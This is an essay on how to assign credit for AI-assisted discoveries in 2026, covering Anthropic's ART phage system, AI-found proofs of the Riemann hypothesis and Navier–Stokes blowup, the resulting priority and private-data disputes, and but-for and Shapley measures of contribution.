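
Nobody knows what ART does for the phage. Anthropic's scientists have not shown that the enzyme is active, or that it acts on the short RNAs from the array. The comparison with CRISPR is based on the layout. CRISPR is a bacterial immune system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool, and its arrays store short guide sequences that direct an enzyme to specific DNA or RNA. An ART array holds 3 to 21 copies of a repeat unit about 200 letters long, and none of the ART systems has the *cas* genes that accompany CRISPR arrays.

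Anthropic argues that only a few known systems share ART's features and that all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA. That is a good reason to study ART, but so few systems are a weak basis for predicting what it does. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told CNN that the results are preliminary and do not demonstrate gene editing. Amodei also wrote that the system's "biotechnological utility (if any)" is not yet clear.

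Some biologists think this gap decides the question of credit. According to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim*, the viral post that the chief executive of Eli Lilly endorsed argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the cluster does. On that view, neither the AI nor any human has made a discovery yet.

The history of CRISPR gives this argument some support. Researchers in Osaka described its repeats in 1987, and others showed experimentally 20 years later that the system protects bacteria against phages. Most of the credit for CRISPR has gone to people who explained it or used it. But historians of CRISPR still start with the repeats, and Jocelyn Bell Burnell counts as the discoverer of the pulsar even though others explained what it was. It seems fairer to say that Claude took a decisive step in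 a small discovery, which may be the start of a large one. People remember the CRISPR repeats because they led to a larger discovery, as plenty of odd patterns in DNA presumably have not.

Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer at MIT and the Broad Institute, read the manuscript before the announcement. He called the finding "genuinely intriguing" and said it "merits further investigation". Zhang is well qualified to judge whether ART is interesting, but in these remarks he did not say how much of the work Claude did or whether other biologists already knew about the system.

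### The dispute with Mario Rodríguez Mestre

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The New York Times reported the claim on September 27 in a story that The Irish Times ran as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre first came across the enzymes in jumbo phages in 2022. His team nicknamed the enzymes "jumbotrons" but had not published anything about them. Mestre also said the team had known about the repeats for more than a year.

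The repeats are the important part of that claim, because Anthropic acknowledged from the start that earlier studies had identified the enzyme. It claimed only that Claude "appears to be the first to notice" the array and the partner gene, and Amodei acknowledged that a Stanford team had found a system "in some ways similar". Mestre's four years with the enzymes therefore do not contradict the announcement, but knowing about the repeats for a year would. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the Times, "Many of us know about these systems." That contradicts Anthropic's claim only if he meant the whole arrangement and not just the enzyme.

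The dispute became bitter because Mestre's team regularly used Claude, Anthropic's AI, to write code and draft manuscripts, and shared unpublished findings with it. Mestre kept drafts of his doctoral dissertation and analyses of these systems in a private Claude account. He told the Times he was concerned that Anthropic had used this information to train later models, and he has since decided to stop using Claude.

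Anthropic replied that it was "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system", that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team has no access to such transcripts. The first statement is consistent with Mestre's account, because his work was unpublished. In the other two, Anthropic denies the most serious possibility, that his work reached Claude or the team through user transcripts.

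In October, Mestre was firmer about the overlap, telling CNN that his work and Anthropic's both report "essentially the same finding" and are not merely studies of similar proteins (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic's announcement of a 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). He was softer on Anthropic's conduct. As Recul relays the interview, he does not claim that Anthropic deliberately took his work, and accepts that he cannot prove it. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on considerably more existing knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies. Anthropic did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

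This weaker complaint has better support than the suspicion about training data. Anthropic's technical report confirms that people directed the second phase, and an expert chose the enzyme family. The only evidence so far for the suspicion about training data is the coincidence. Two groups studying the same family of enzymes in the same kind of virus could easily notice the same repeats, particularly if one of them can use 949 agent sessions to look.

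In the second phase of Anthropic's project, people directed the analysis and Claude wrote the code. Mestre's team in Copenhagen also used Claude for code, and nobody has suggested that Claude discovered the jumbotrons. If writing code under direction earns no credit for that discovery, it should earn none for ART either, and Claude's credit for ART should rest on the search alone.

### What could settle it

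The dispute contains three questions, and different evidence would answer each of them.

The easiest question to answer is whether Mestre's team saw the repeats first. Dated drafts, analysis files and emails could show this, if a neutral biologist compared them with Anthropic's report and confirmed that they describe the same enzymes, array and partner gene. A clear match would give the Copenhagen team priority among the specialists, but it would not show that Claude had learned anything from them.

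It is harder to establish whether information leaked from Mestre's account into the model. The most direct check would be for an independent auditor to search Anthropic's training data for distinctive passages from the dissertation. A simpler test, which outsiders could try, is to see whether the version of Mythos 5 that ran the search connects the nickname "jumbotrons" with reverse transcriptases in phages when its internet access is switched off. The nickname was unpublished until late September, so a leak would be very likely if the model made the connection. Failure to make it would be much weaker evidence against a leak, because a model can't repeat everything in its training data.

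Another useful experiment would be to plant artificial repeat arrays beside ordinary genes and see whether the same model reports them. If it reliably did, it would not have needed Mestre's drafts to notice ART. The model would quite likely pass this test, given the internal signals that Yoon and colleagues describe, but it could have the general skill and still have had a hint about where to use it.

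The third question is how much direction people gave. The complete prompt and a record of any earlier searches that Anthropic abandoned would help answer it. A single instruction is good evidence of autonomy if it worked the first time, but weaker evidence if it was the tenth version and experts had rewritten it after each disappointing run, because their judgments about what went wrong would then be part of the search. Bot Mutiny concluded in early October that the public reporting did not establish who found ART first or how Claude came to flag it.

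### Three mathematical results

Mathematics has no laboratory stage, so an AI can in principle do all the work from the idea to the finished proof. Three results from the last months of 2026 are all correct, but people describe the AI's part in each quite differently.

The division of labour is clearest in the refutation of two hypotheses about how fast computers can solve certain problems. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. Simple methods take about n² steps, and the 3SUM hypothesis was that no method could bring the exponent below 2 by any fixed amount. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the corresponding hypothesis put the limit at an exponent of 3. Computer scientists had relied on both hypotheses, showing that many other problems could not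 be solved faster unless one of these two problems could.

In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, refuted the 3SUM and APSP conjectures with algorithms whose running times have exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. Vassilevska Williams wrote in a note on the write-up that an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and that she and Alman then simplified and strengthened it.

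That order of events makes the credit fairly easy to assign. Any exponent below 2 by a fixed amount refutes the 3SUM hypothesis, so the model had already refuted it when the authors started to improve its argument. Alman and Vassilevska Williams deserve part of the credit for the published exponents and the readable proof. Their improvements matter to other researchers, who have to understand the method before they can extend it. The speed-up has no practical value yet. Ignoring constant factors, an exponent of 1.9992 instead of 2 reduces the running time by less than 2% on a list of a billion numbers.

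The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a much bigger result, but the AI's share of the work is less clear. The hypothesis states that every non-trivial zero of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, has real part 1/2. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of it and of a generalization to related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. He posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper, as Maier (2026) describes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

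The checking step is the best documented. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent checkers accepted the result. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a further check at the University of Waterloo, covering all 175,187 files, which found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein used Claude Code to run this check, but the result came from the proof checkers.

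It is also fairly certain that software wrote nearly all of the formal text, because a person writing 500 lines of Lean a day would need more than 90 years to produce 17 million. This is little evidence of autonomy, since transcribing an argument that somebody else has worked out is not a decisive step.

The decisive step was finding the argument. In his note, Alpöge credits this to himself "working with Claude", and Rubinstein writes that the proof was "found with" Claude. Under either description, a mathematician could have had the main idea and left the details to the model, or the model could have had the idea while a mathematician chose among its attempts. Both are possible, since Alpöge has the expertise to find such an argument, and the results on unit distances and 3SUM show that models can too.

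The lack of a complete human explanation weakly suggests that the model worked out much of the argument's structure, and not just the routine parts. Mathematicians normally understand an argument before they formalize it, but here the formal proof came out first and others are still working backwards from it. Rubinstein has written a 265-page draft guide with the help of Claude and two other AI systems, Codex and Gemini. The draft derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, which it reduces to thirteen further statements that it does not prove outright. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) noted on November 25 that the proof still lacked a complete human explanation. But Alpöge may understand far more of the argument than would fit in a four-page note.

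Other people have already started to simplify the credit. The Lean and Mathlib communities congratulate Alpöge on "Alpöge's proof", while Rubinstein calls it the "Alpöge/Claude proof". A reader who sees only the first label may under-credit the AI. *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, an earlier paper on the same subject, names Claude as the only author of a proof that at least two thirds of the zeros lie on the critical line, and a reader who sees only that byline may over-credit the AI. Bylines follow a convention about authorship, and somebody still chose the problem and decided that the answer was worth releasing. Neither a label nor a byline can replace a record of who proposed what.

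On December 2, 2026, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra made the conjecture in the 1980s to predict how often each possible class group should occur. A class group measures how far a number field departs from the rule that every whole number factors into primes in only one way. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture...* (2026) attributes the work to a team of AI agents that ran on an internal version of Gemini 4, with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano. A computer checked the main theorems.

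Guidance could mean that Pagano picked a promising case and read the agents' drafts, in which case the agents took most of the decisive steps. It could also mean that Pagano told them which lemma to try next and when to give up on an approach, which would make their role much closer to that of the coding agent in the physics project. The computer check would give the same result either way. Pagano's messages to the agents, in order and including the failed attempts, would show which description is right.

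## Priority: who had the idea first and whose work it used

Pagano's messages to the agents would not show whether somebody outside the project had the idea first, or whose work the agents used. Priority means who reached a result first, and provenance means the earlier work, data and conversations behind it. People who feel wronged on either count tend to say "they took our idea", which can describe four different situations.

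Two groups may reach the same result independently. Neither has done anything wrong, so both deserve credit, and each should publish the dates of its work and cite the other.

A group that builds on published work without citing it should add the citation, even after publication. AI makes this omission easier, because a model trained on most of the literature can reproduce an idea without its operators knowing where it came from. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), nine mathematicians who advise AI companies without pay, asks companies to search for related ideas and cite the papers that introduced them, even if the model found those ideas independently. Companies then don't have to show that a model did not use something it trained on, which is very hard to do.

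A group that solves a problem after hearing that it can be solved has not used anyone else's argument, so it has nothing to cite and no reason to share authorship. But readers who do not know about the tip will overestimate the achievement. Disclosing the tip would correct this, and AGMAI asks companies to document how they came to use AI on each problem.

A group may also use someone's private material, such as an unpublished draft or a conversation with a chatbot. Mestre suspected Anthropic of doing this. A citation cannot make up for it, because the owner never agreed to make the material public. Someone with access to the company's data has to investigate before any remedy is decided, which might be joint authorship, a withdrawn claim to priority or compensation.

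The finished papers can look much the same in all four situations, so comparing them rarely settles which one occurred.

### Why a rumour helps

Anyone who works on a famous open problem risks wasting the effort, because the problem may be beyond every known method. News that somebody has solved it removes most of that risk, even if none of the proof has leaked. Suppose a company can spend $3 million on a run of its AI and puts the chance of success at 1 in 100. It would spend an average of $300 million per solution. If a credible rumour raises the chance to 1 in 3, the average falls to $9 million.

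A rumour may also narrow the search. A group that hears only that someone has settled a conjecture still has to try both proving and disproving it. If the group hears the word "counterexample", it can stop trying to prove the conjecture, and the name of the method might tell it nearly everything it needs. In Gowers's terms, such a rumour supplies the first hint or two.

A rumour can have these effects even if it is false, as one did in September 2026.

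### What OpenAI proved about fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. If u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (internal friction) and f a force from outside, such as a propeller, then

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f.

The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid as it moves. The right side is the sum of the pressure, friction and outside forces on it. A second equation, ∇·u = 0, means that the fluid does not compress.

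Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite within a finite time, which they call a singularity or "blowup". In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars, and listed four statements. Proving any one of them would solve the problem. Statement A is that a flow with no outside force always stays smooth in infinite space, and B is the same claim for a box that repeats forever. Statements C and D are that a flow under a smooth outside force can break down in those two settings.

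OpenAI's system proved statements C and D of the Navier–Stokes problem. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest and, under a smooth force, forms a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a long, thin shape. The vortex shrinks and speeds up until its velocity becomes infinite, while the total energy stays finite.

The difficulty is keeping the force smooth. It is easy to write down an incompressible flow that blows up and use the equation to find the force that would produce it, but that force will usually blow up too, and an infinite force would be expected to produce infinite speed. For the force to stay smooth, the flow must be balanced so precisely that the terms for acceleration, pressure and friction cancel almost completely even as they grow without limit. The theorem has no immediate practical use, because a real fluid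 consists of molecules and cannot move infinitely fast.

The Euler equations are the same equations with the viscosity set to zero. They matter here because OpenAI's rivals had solved an Euler problem first. The rivals were Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who later announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge works for Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI. Between them, the two sides announced four breakdown results:

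| Equations | Outside force | Who announced it | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | Smooth | Alpöge and Buckmaster | September 7 |
| Euler | None | OpenAI | September 8 |
| Navier–Stokes | Smooth | OpenAI | September 8 |
| Navier–Stokes | None | Alpöge and Buckmaster | November 20 |

### Twenty-five days

The two sides largely agree about the dates. The sequence below combines OpenAI's account with Buckmaster's, parts of which appear in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

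- **August 15.** After most of a year of slow progress, Buckmaster and Alpöge had a proof of breakdown for the Euler equations with a smooth force. They had used several AI models, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. They verified the proof in Lean on August 22 and began turning it into something readable.
- **August 28.** OpenAI started training a new internal model.
- **September 1.** OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize Problems. They set the new model to work on all the open ones.
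- **September 3.** Buckmaster, who had heard a similar rumour and thought it was probably about him, wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI. He said that he and Alpöge had work they were confident in and would post it shortly.
- **September 5.** OpenAI's agents finished their Navier–Stokes proof, about 88 hours after the first agents started. Translating it into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.
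- **September 6.** OpenAI contacted the pair. Buckmaster spoke twice with Sébastien Bubeck and another OpenAI researcher.
- **September 7.** Shortly before midnight, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their results, earlier than they had planned. Buckmaster apologized for the Euler paper, which he called "AI slop".
- **September 8.** OpenAI announced its proof about 12 hours later.

The rumour that Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved a Millennium Prize Problem was false. They had solved a closely related problem, and believed they could also handle a version of Navier–Stokes with weaker friction. The rumour still led OpenAI to spend heavily on the right problem. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost of solving it in the "millions of dollars". OpenAI also attributes the run to a sudden improvement in its model, so the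 rumour may have affected only the timing.

OpenAI's description of the run suggests that the rumour did not point to a method. The company gave statements A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others. It also set them some easier problems, including the Euler equations without an outside force. Nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem in about 50 hours. People at OpenAI then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents from the other problems and gave them the Euler proof. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once. During the run, the researchers used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

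### Authorship and private data

The two sides disagree about what happened on the September 6 calls. OpenAI says it believed the pair had also solved Navier–Stokes, so it offered to release the results at the same time and recognize the pair's priority in a joint announcement. It says it learned only then that their result was for the Euler equations.

Buckmaster gives a less friendly account, which Torres (2026) summarizes in *No. 025*, an issue of a newsletter about AI in science. He says Bubeck proposed a paper on the Navier–Stokes result with Buckmaster as its only author, leaving out Alpöge because he worked at Anthropic. Buckmaster declined. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck denied trying to strip Alpöge of credit for his own work but apologized for one remark. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed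 Bubeck within the hour.

If Buckmaster's account is right, the proposed paper would have been a poor remedy. Its only author would have been a mathematician who had not seen the proof, and it would have excluded a collaborator because of his employer. Neither company is neutral. OpenAI benefits if its model appears to have worked alone, and Anthropic benefits if its competitor's biggest result looks tainted. Buckmaster says his collaboration with Alpöge was personal and did not involve either employer.

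The more serious question is whether the pair's unpublished work helped OpenAI's model. Buckmaster wrote that they had put all their drafts into Codex throughout the project, but that he did not know whether OpenAI had used them and was not accusing anyone. The word "forced" made him suspicious. Hardly anyone else was trying to reach the prize problem through a smooth outside force, and he did not think a model would choose that approach within days from the problem statement alone.

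This is weak evidence of a leak. Two of the four possible answers in the official problem statement involve the forced version, and OpenAI assigned agents to all four. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, which probably contained the published papers on forced breakdown. They therefore had a legitimate way to find the approach.

OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that they accessed no specific user data to solve the problem. That rules out somebody looking up the drafts during the run, but not every way the work could have reached the model. OpenAI says it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, though it considers this unlikely and adds that the proofs differ significantly.

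The dates do not rule out the possibility, because the pair had their Euler proof almost two weeks before OpenAI started training the new model. Outsiders cannot settle the question without knowing what data the model trained on and when OpenAI collected it.

Torres also relays an allegation by the mathematicians Andreas Thom and Gábor Kun, who believe that an OpenAI model was trained on their ChatGPT discussions of a conjecture about infinite groups before the model produced a counterexample. Torres sees a pattern in the two cases. That seems premature, because many specialists now discuss open problems with chatbots while AI companies try to solve the best-known ones. Some overlaps would occur even if no company trained on private conversations. But it is reasonable to expect OpenAI to provide the evidence, since nobody else can search its training data.

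### The work that both sides used

Diego Córdoba, of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid, and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa have the strongest claim to the underlying idea, though neither took part in the September dispute. They had spent years constructing breakdowns using an outside force. Most other researchers were following a 2013 result by Thomas Hou and Guo Luo, who used computer simulations to study a fluid inside a cylinder. In his 2021 dissertation, Martínez-Zoroa developed a method that needed no computer.

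The method builds a solution from an infinite sequence of layers. As Tao (2026) explains it, each new layer is a small ripple, much finer than the existing flow. The flow amplifies the ripple exponentially, while the ripple barely affects the flow. Just before the layer would blow up, the ripple becomes the dominant flow and amplifies the next, finer ripple. By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had used such a sequence to prove breakdown for a version of the Euler equations, but the forces for the layers added up to a total force too rough for the prize problem. Alpöge and Buckmaster, with a great deal of help from AI, found a way to make the total force smooth.

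Buckmaster credited the idea to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa on the day he announced his own results, and said that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics. *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (Tao, 2026) also presented the new papers as building on the pair's work. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story. Martínez-Zoroa said it would have been nice if he and Córdoba had finished the work themselves, but that he was very happy for Buckmaster.

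Quanta reports that OpenAI's team also relied heavily on this work. In the main text of its announcement, OpenAI goes back to Jean Leray's work in 1934 and congratulates Alpöge and Buckmaster, but does not mention Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa. A company announcement need not list every source, and the single narrowing vortex OpenAI describes does not sound much like the earlier work's cascade of layers. Specialists would have to compare the two constructions to say how much the agents borrowed. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), by an anonymous Belgian researcher, also objects to the manuscript's title page. The page lists "OPENAI" as the only author, so readers cannot tell which parts came from the company's researchers, from the agents or from earlier work.

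This complaint is better supported by evidence than the suspicion about private data, and it would be much easier to fix. OpenAI could do so with a few sentences about where the forced approach came from.

### The stronger result in November

OpenAI's theorem showed that a fluid can break down under an outside force, but it left open statements A and B, which say that a fluid always stays smooth without one. Many mathematicians regard the version without a force as the real problem. On November 20, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can break down with no outside force.

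*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) lists three new results in order of how well people had digested them. The first is a readable proof for the Euler equations without a force, which Alpöge and Buckmaster wrote with Matei Coiculescu and formalized in Lean. The second is the Navier–Stokes result. *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) describes a 79-page paper that depends on a numerical calculation, which Alpöge and Buckmaster had not released by November 21. Both proofs involved heavy use of AI.

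OpenAI keeps its priority for the forced version despite the November result. It was also the first to announce a breakdown of the Euler equations without a force, in September. This time Alpöge and Buckmaster were the ones who knew that a rival had already solved a closely related problem.

### Yang–Mills and what a computer cannot check

In these disputes, nobody's claim to credit depended on whether the proofs were correct. The mathematician Olga Holtz wrote, in a post that Torres quotes, that Lean verification "cannot, by itself, settle scientific credit". Verification also cannot guarantee that a valid formal proof proves the theorem its authors announced, as OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists showed.

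Yang–Mills theory describes, among other things, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists have used its quantum version for decades without a proof that it is a consistent mathematical object in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). Solving the Millennium Prize Problem requires that proof and a proof that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI's proof concerns only the first part.

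OpenAI took the proof to five experts, led by the physicist David Gross, who had neither expected nor asked for it. On November 3, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and the problem statement in Lean matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal proof agreed with the informal one.

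In their statement of November 25, Douglas and colleagues report that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. Douglas and colleagues do not specify what was missing. A formal theorem of this kind states that an object with certain properties exists, and if the list of properties is too short, a much simpler object may also fit it. For example, a theory whose particles never interact satisfies the usual general axioms for a quantum field theory, so a theorem that listed only those axioms could be true without anyone having constructed Yang–Mills theory.

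The Riemann hypothesis was easier in this respect because Mathlib already contained a statement of it that experts had vetted. For Yang–Mills, experts had to do part of that work after the proof arrived.

The committee also found that the proof did not properly credit the earlier work its construction relies on. A proof checker could not have found this, because a missing citation does not make any line false. The committee is well qualified to judge, but its statement does not name the missing work, so readers cannot tell how much of the idea was OpenAI's.

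Some people criticized the committee for keeping OpenAI's material private during its review. The committee replied that a short, fixed delay lets reviewers publish a proof together with an explanation of what it does and does not establish. But it conceded that the physics community should decide such a policy in an open discussion. Until then it will not delay releases, and on November 25 it published everything it still held, marking each item as unassessed.

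During a delay, other groups know that the problem has been solved but have no proof to cite or compare with their own. But anyone who finishes a proof in that time can show fairly easily that they did not copy OpenAI's. The committee has already received several other submissions on four-dimensional Yang–Mills theory, so the timing may matter.

### The Fields medallists' declaration

Three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration, which Tao (2026) reproduced in his blog post *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They argue that AI companies treat famous problems as benchmarks, whereas mathematicians value them mainly for the understanding that people gain by working on them. The medallists also complain that companies often rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to write them up properly or cite relevant earlier work. They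 say this raises "severe attribution and plagiarism questions".

The declaration calls on the companies, mathematicians and society to address these issues urgently, but it proposes no rule about citations, private data or the timing of announcements. It carries weight because of who signed it, including Tao, who had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only a few months earlier (Howlett, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*). More than 7,000 people signed within a week.

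Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) includes a reply by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, who predicts that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He argues that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully understood, and that machine-made proofs extend this practice. This is a fair answer to the concern about understanding, but it does not address plagiarism. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, replies that nobody should have expected companies to share mathematicians' goals. He adds that universities and journals have rewarded output for decades, and thinks the medallists missed a chance to change that.

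Gowers, a Fields medallist, agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), he objects to the idea that understanding must always come before solving problems, since some mathematicians, including him, put solving problems first. He discloses contacts at OpenAI and early access to some of its models, but says the company has never paid him.

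OpenAI responded by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. The mathematicians chose instead to form an independent group, which became AGMAI. Gowers joined, as did Martin Hairer, who had signed the declaration. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) stresses that the members take no money and have accepted no limits on what they say in public, apart from ordinary confidentiality.

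On September 21, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the same internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems. Such an announcement can have the same effect as the September rumour, because other groups learn what is within reach before they can read or cite the proofs. The advisory group (AGMAI) asked mathematicians for their views, received over 600 replies and published its recommendations on September 29. These are far more specific than the declaration. Besides the rules on citations and on how a company chose its problem, AGMAI asks companies to release significant results as soon as possible and to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use.

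OpenAI released a large collection of manuscripts on October 6. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), founded by mathematicians the month before, objected the next day. In its *Statements* (2026), AHM accuses OpenAI of ignoring AGMAI's central premise, that companies should not run such tests at all, and calls the release of over 700 files at once "a demonstration of power". The accusation is only partly fair, because AGMAI had also asked for the prompt release of results that already existed. OpenAI then pledged $5 million to a math foundation, as Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) reported on October 16. AGMAI had asked for funding too, to help people understand the new proofs, but it expected companies to trace and cite the earlier ideas themselves before releasing anything.

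## Counterfactual contribution: what would have happened without the AI

Being first does not show how much difference a group made. If OpenAI had never attempted the Navier–Stokes problem, someone else might have solved it within months, or it might have stayed open for decades. Lawyers approach similar questions with a "but for" test, asking whether the outcome would have happened without one party's involvement. For discoveries, the answer is seldom a plain yes or no, so it helps to think in probabilities.

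### Measuring a contribution

Let v be the chance that a given set of contributors reaches a result by a given date. The AI's but-for contribution is

v(with the AI) − v(without the AI).

Suppose some chemists want a usable compound within five years. Alone, they have a 30% chance. The AI alone has no chance, because it can't make or test anything. Together they have a 50% chance, so the AI's but-for contribution is 20 percentage points. In ten such projects, about three would succeed anyway and two more would succeed because of the AI. Someone looking at one of the five successes can't tell which kind it is. Even if they knew the exact odds, they could say only that it had a 40% chance of depending on the AI.

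When a result is likely to come eventually, it makes more sense to ask how many years sooner it came because of the AI. If the chemists' chance of finding the compound stays the same each year, they would wait about 14 years on average without the AI and about 7 with it, so the AI would bring the result forward by roughly 7 years. But if another laboratory was going to find the compound in two years, the AI brought it forward by at most two years.

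The time an AI appears to save also depends on which human time it is compared with. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a test in which Claude took 23 minutes to process raw data from nuclear magnetic resonance, a method chemists use to confirm a compound's structure. Claude was slower than a contract laboratory, whose own records show about two minutes of hands-on work for such a spectrum. It was somewhat faster than a chemist doing the full analysis of a sample, which Anthropic says takes half an hour to an hour. The laboratory's finished report took four days to arrive, far longer than Claude took, though the sample presumably spent much of that time in a queue.

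But-for contributions also don't sum to the project's chance of success. The chemists' contribution is 0.5, since nothing happens without them, and the AI's is 0.2, which makes 0.7 for a project with a 0.5 chance of success. In 1953, the mathematician and economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the total. A contributor's Shapley value is the rise in v when they join, averaged over every order in which the contributors could join one at a time.

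The AI and the chemists can join in two orders. The AI adds 0 if it joins first and 0.2 if it joins second, so its Shapley share is the average, 0.1. The chemists add 0.3 if they join first and 0.5 if they join second, so their share is 0.4. The two shares add up to 0.5.

If the project adds a second AI tool that is just as good as the first but contributes nothing once the first is in use, the project can lose either tool without harm, so each tool's but-for contribution falls to 0. The chemists and the two tools can now join in six orders, and a tool raises the chance of success only when it joins after the chemists and before the other tool. That happens in one of the six orders, so each tool's Shapley share is 0.2 ÷ 6, or about 0.03.

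| | One AI tool | Two equally good tools |
|---|---|---|
| But-for contribution of each tool | 0.2 | 0 |
| Shapley share of each tool | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Chemists' Shapley share | 0.4 | 0.43 |
| But-for contribution of all the AI together | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The but-for measure is the right one for a laboratory deciding whether to keep paying for a tool, given everything else it has. It misleads anyone who concludes that AI as a whole is dispensable because each tool is. The Shapley share suits people who have to divide something, such as royalties or a prize. But it averages over situations that could never occur, such as an AI working before any chemists have joined the project. It also depends on who counts as a contributor. If the project could not have run without a public database, counting the database's owners as a contributor lowers the single AI tool's share from 0.1 to 0.07, although nothing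 about the AI has changed.

### Overdetermination and multiple discovery

Philosophers call the case with two tools overdetermination. In their standard example, two assassins shoot a victim at the same moment. Either shot alone would have been fatal, so by the but-for test, neither assassin caused the death, which is plainly wrong.

*Responsibility and Blame* (Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, 2004) replaces the yes-or-no counterfactual test with a degree of responsibility. The degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before a contributor became decisive. If two assassins each fire a fatal shot, each gets 1/2, because only the other shot has to be removed. A voter in an 11–0 decision gets 1/6, because five others would have to switch sides first. If a project needed AI to succeed and had two tools that would each have been enough, each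 tool gets 1/2, while the chemists it could not have succeeded without get 1.

This fits the intuition that a redundant tool still contributed. But the count ignores how likely the changes were, so a rival tool that nobody in the laboratory would have thought to try reduces the first tool's responsibility as much as one already installed on the next computer.

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it is a mistake to consider only the effects of single acts and ignore the combined effects of a set of acts. Whether a particular model mattered is likewise a separate question from whether AI mattered. Both sides of the Navier–Stokes dispute relied on AI, and Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result about ten weeks after OpenAI's. If they did not need OpenAI's proof to get there, the result would have come perhaps ten weeks later without OpenAI's model, but it could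 have taken decades longer without any AI.

The sociologist Robert Merton thought that such coincidences were normal. His *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) reports on 264 cases of independent multiple discovery that he studied with Elinor Barber. Of these, 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. He argued that many discoveries with only one known discoverer are really multiples in which the others gave up when they saw the result in print. This is a good reason not to assume that a discovery had no rivals just because none were visible. Before Anthropic announced its own finding, few outsiders could have known that Mestre's group in Copenhagen was studying ART's enzymes. But we can't tell from Merton's list how common true singletons are, because he collected multiples.

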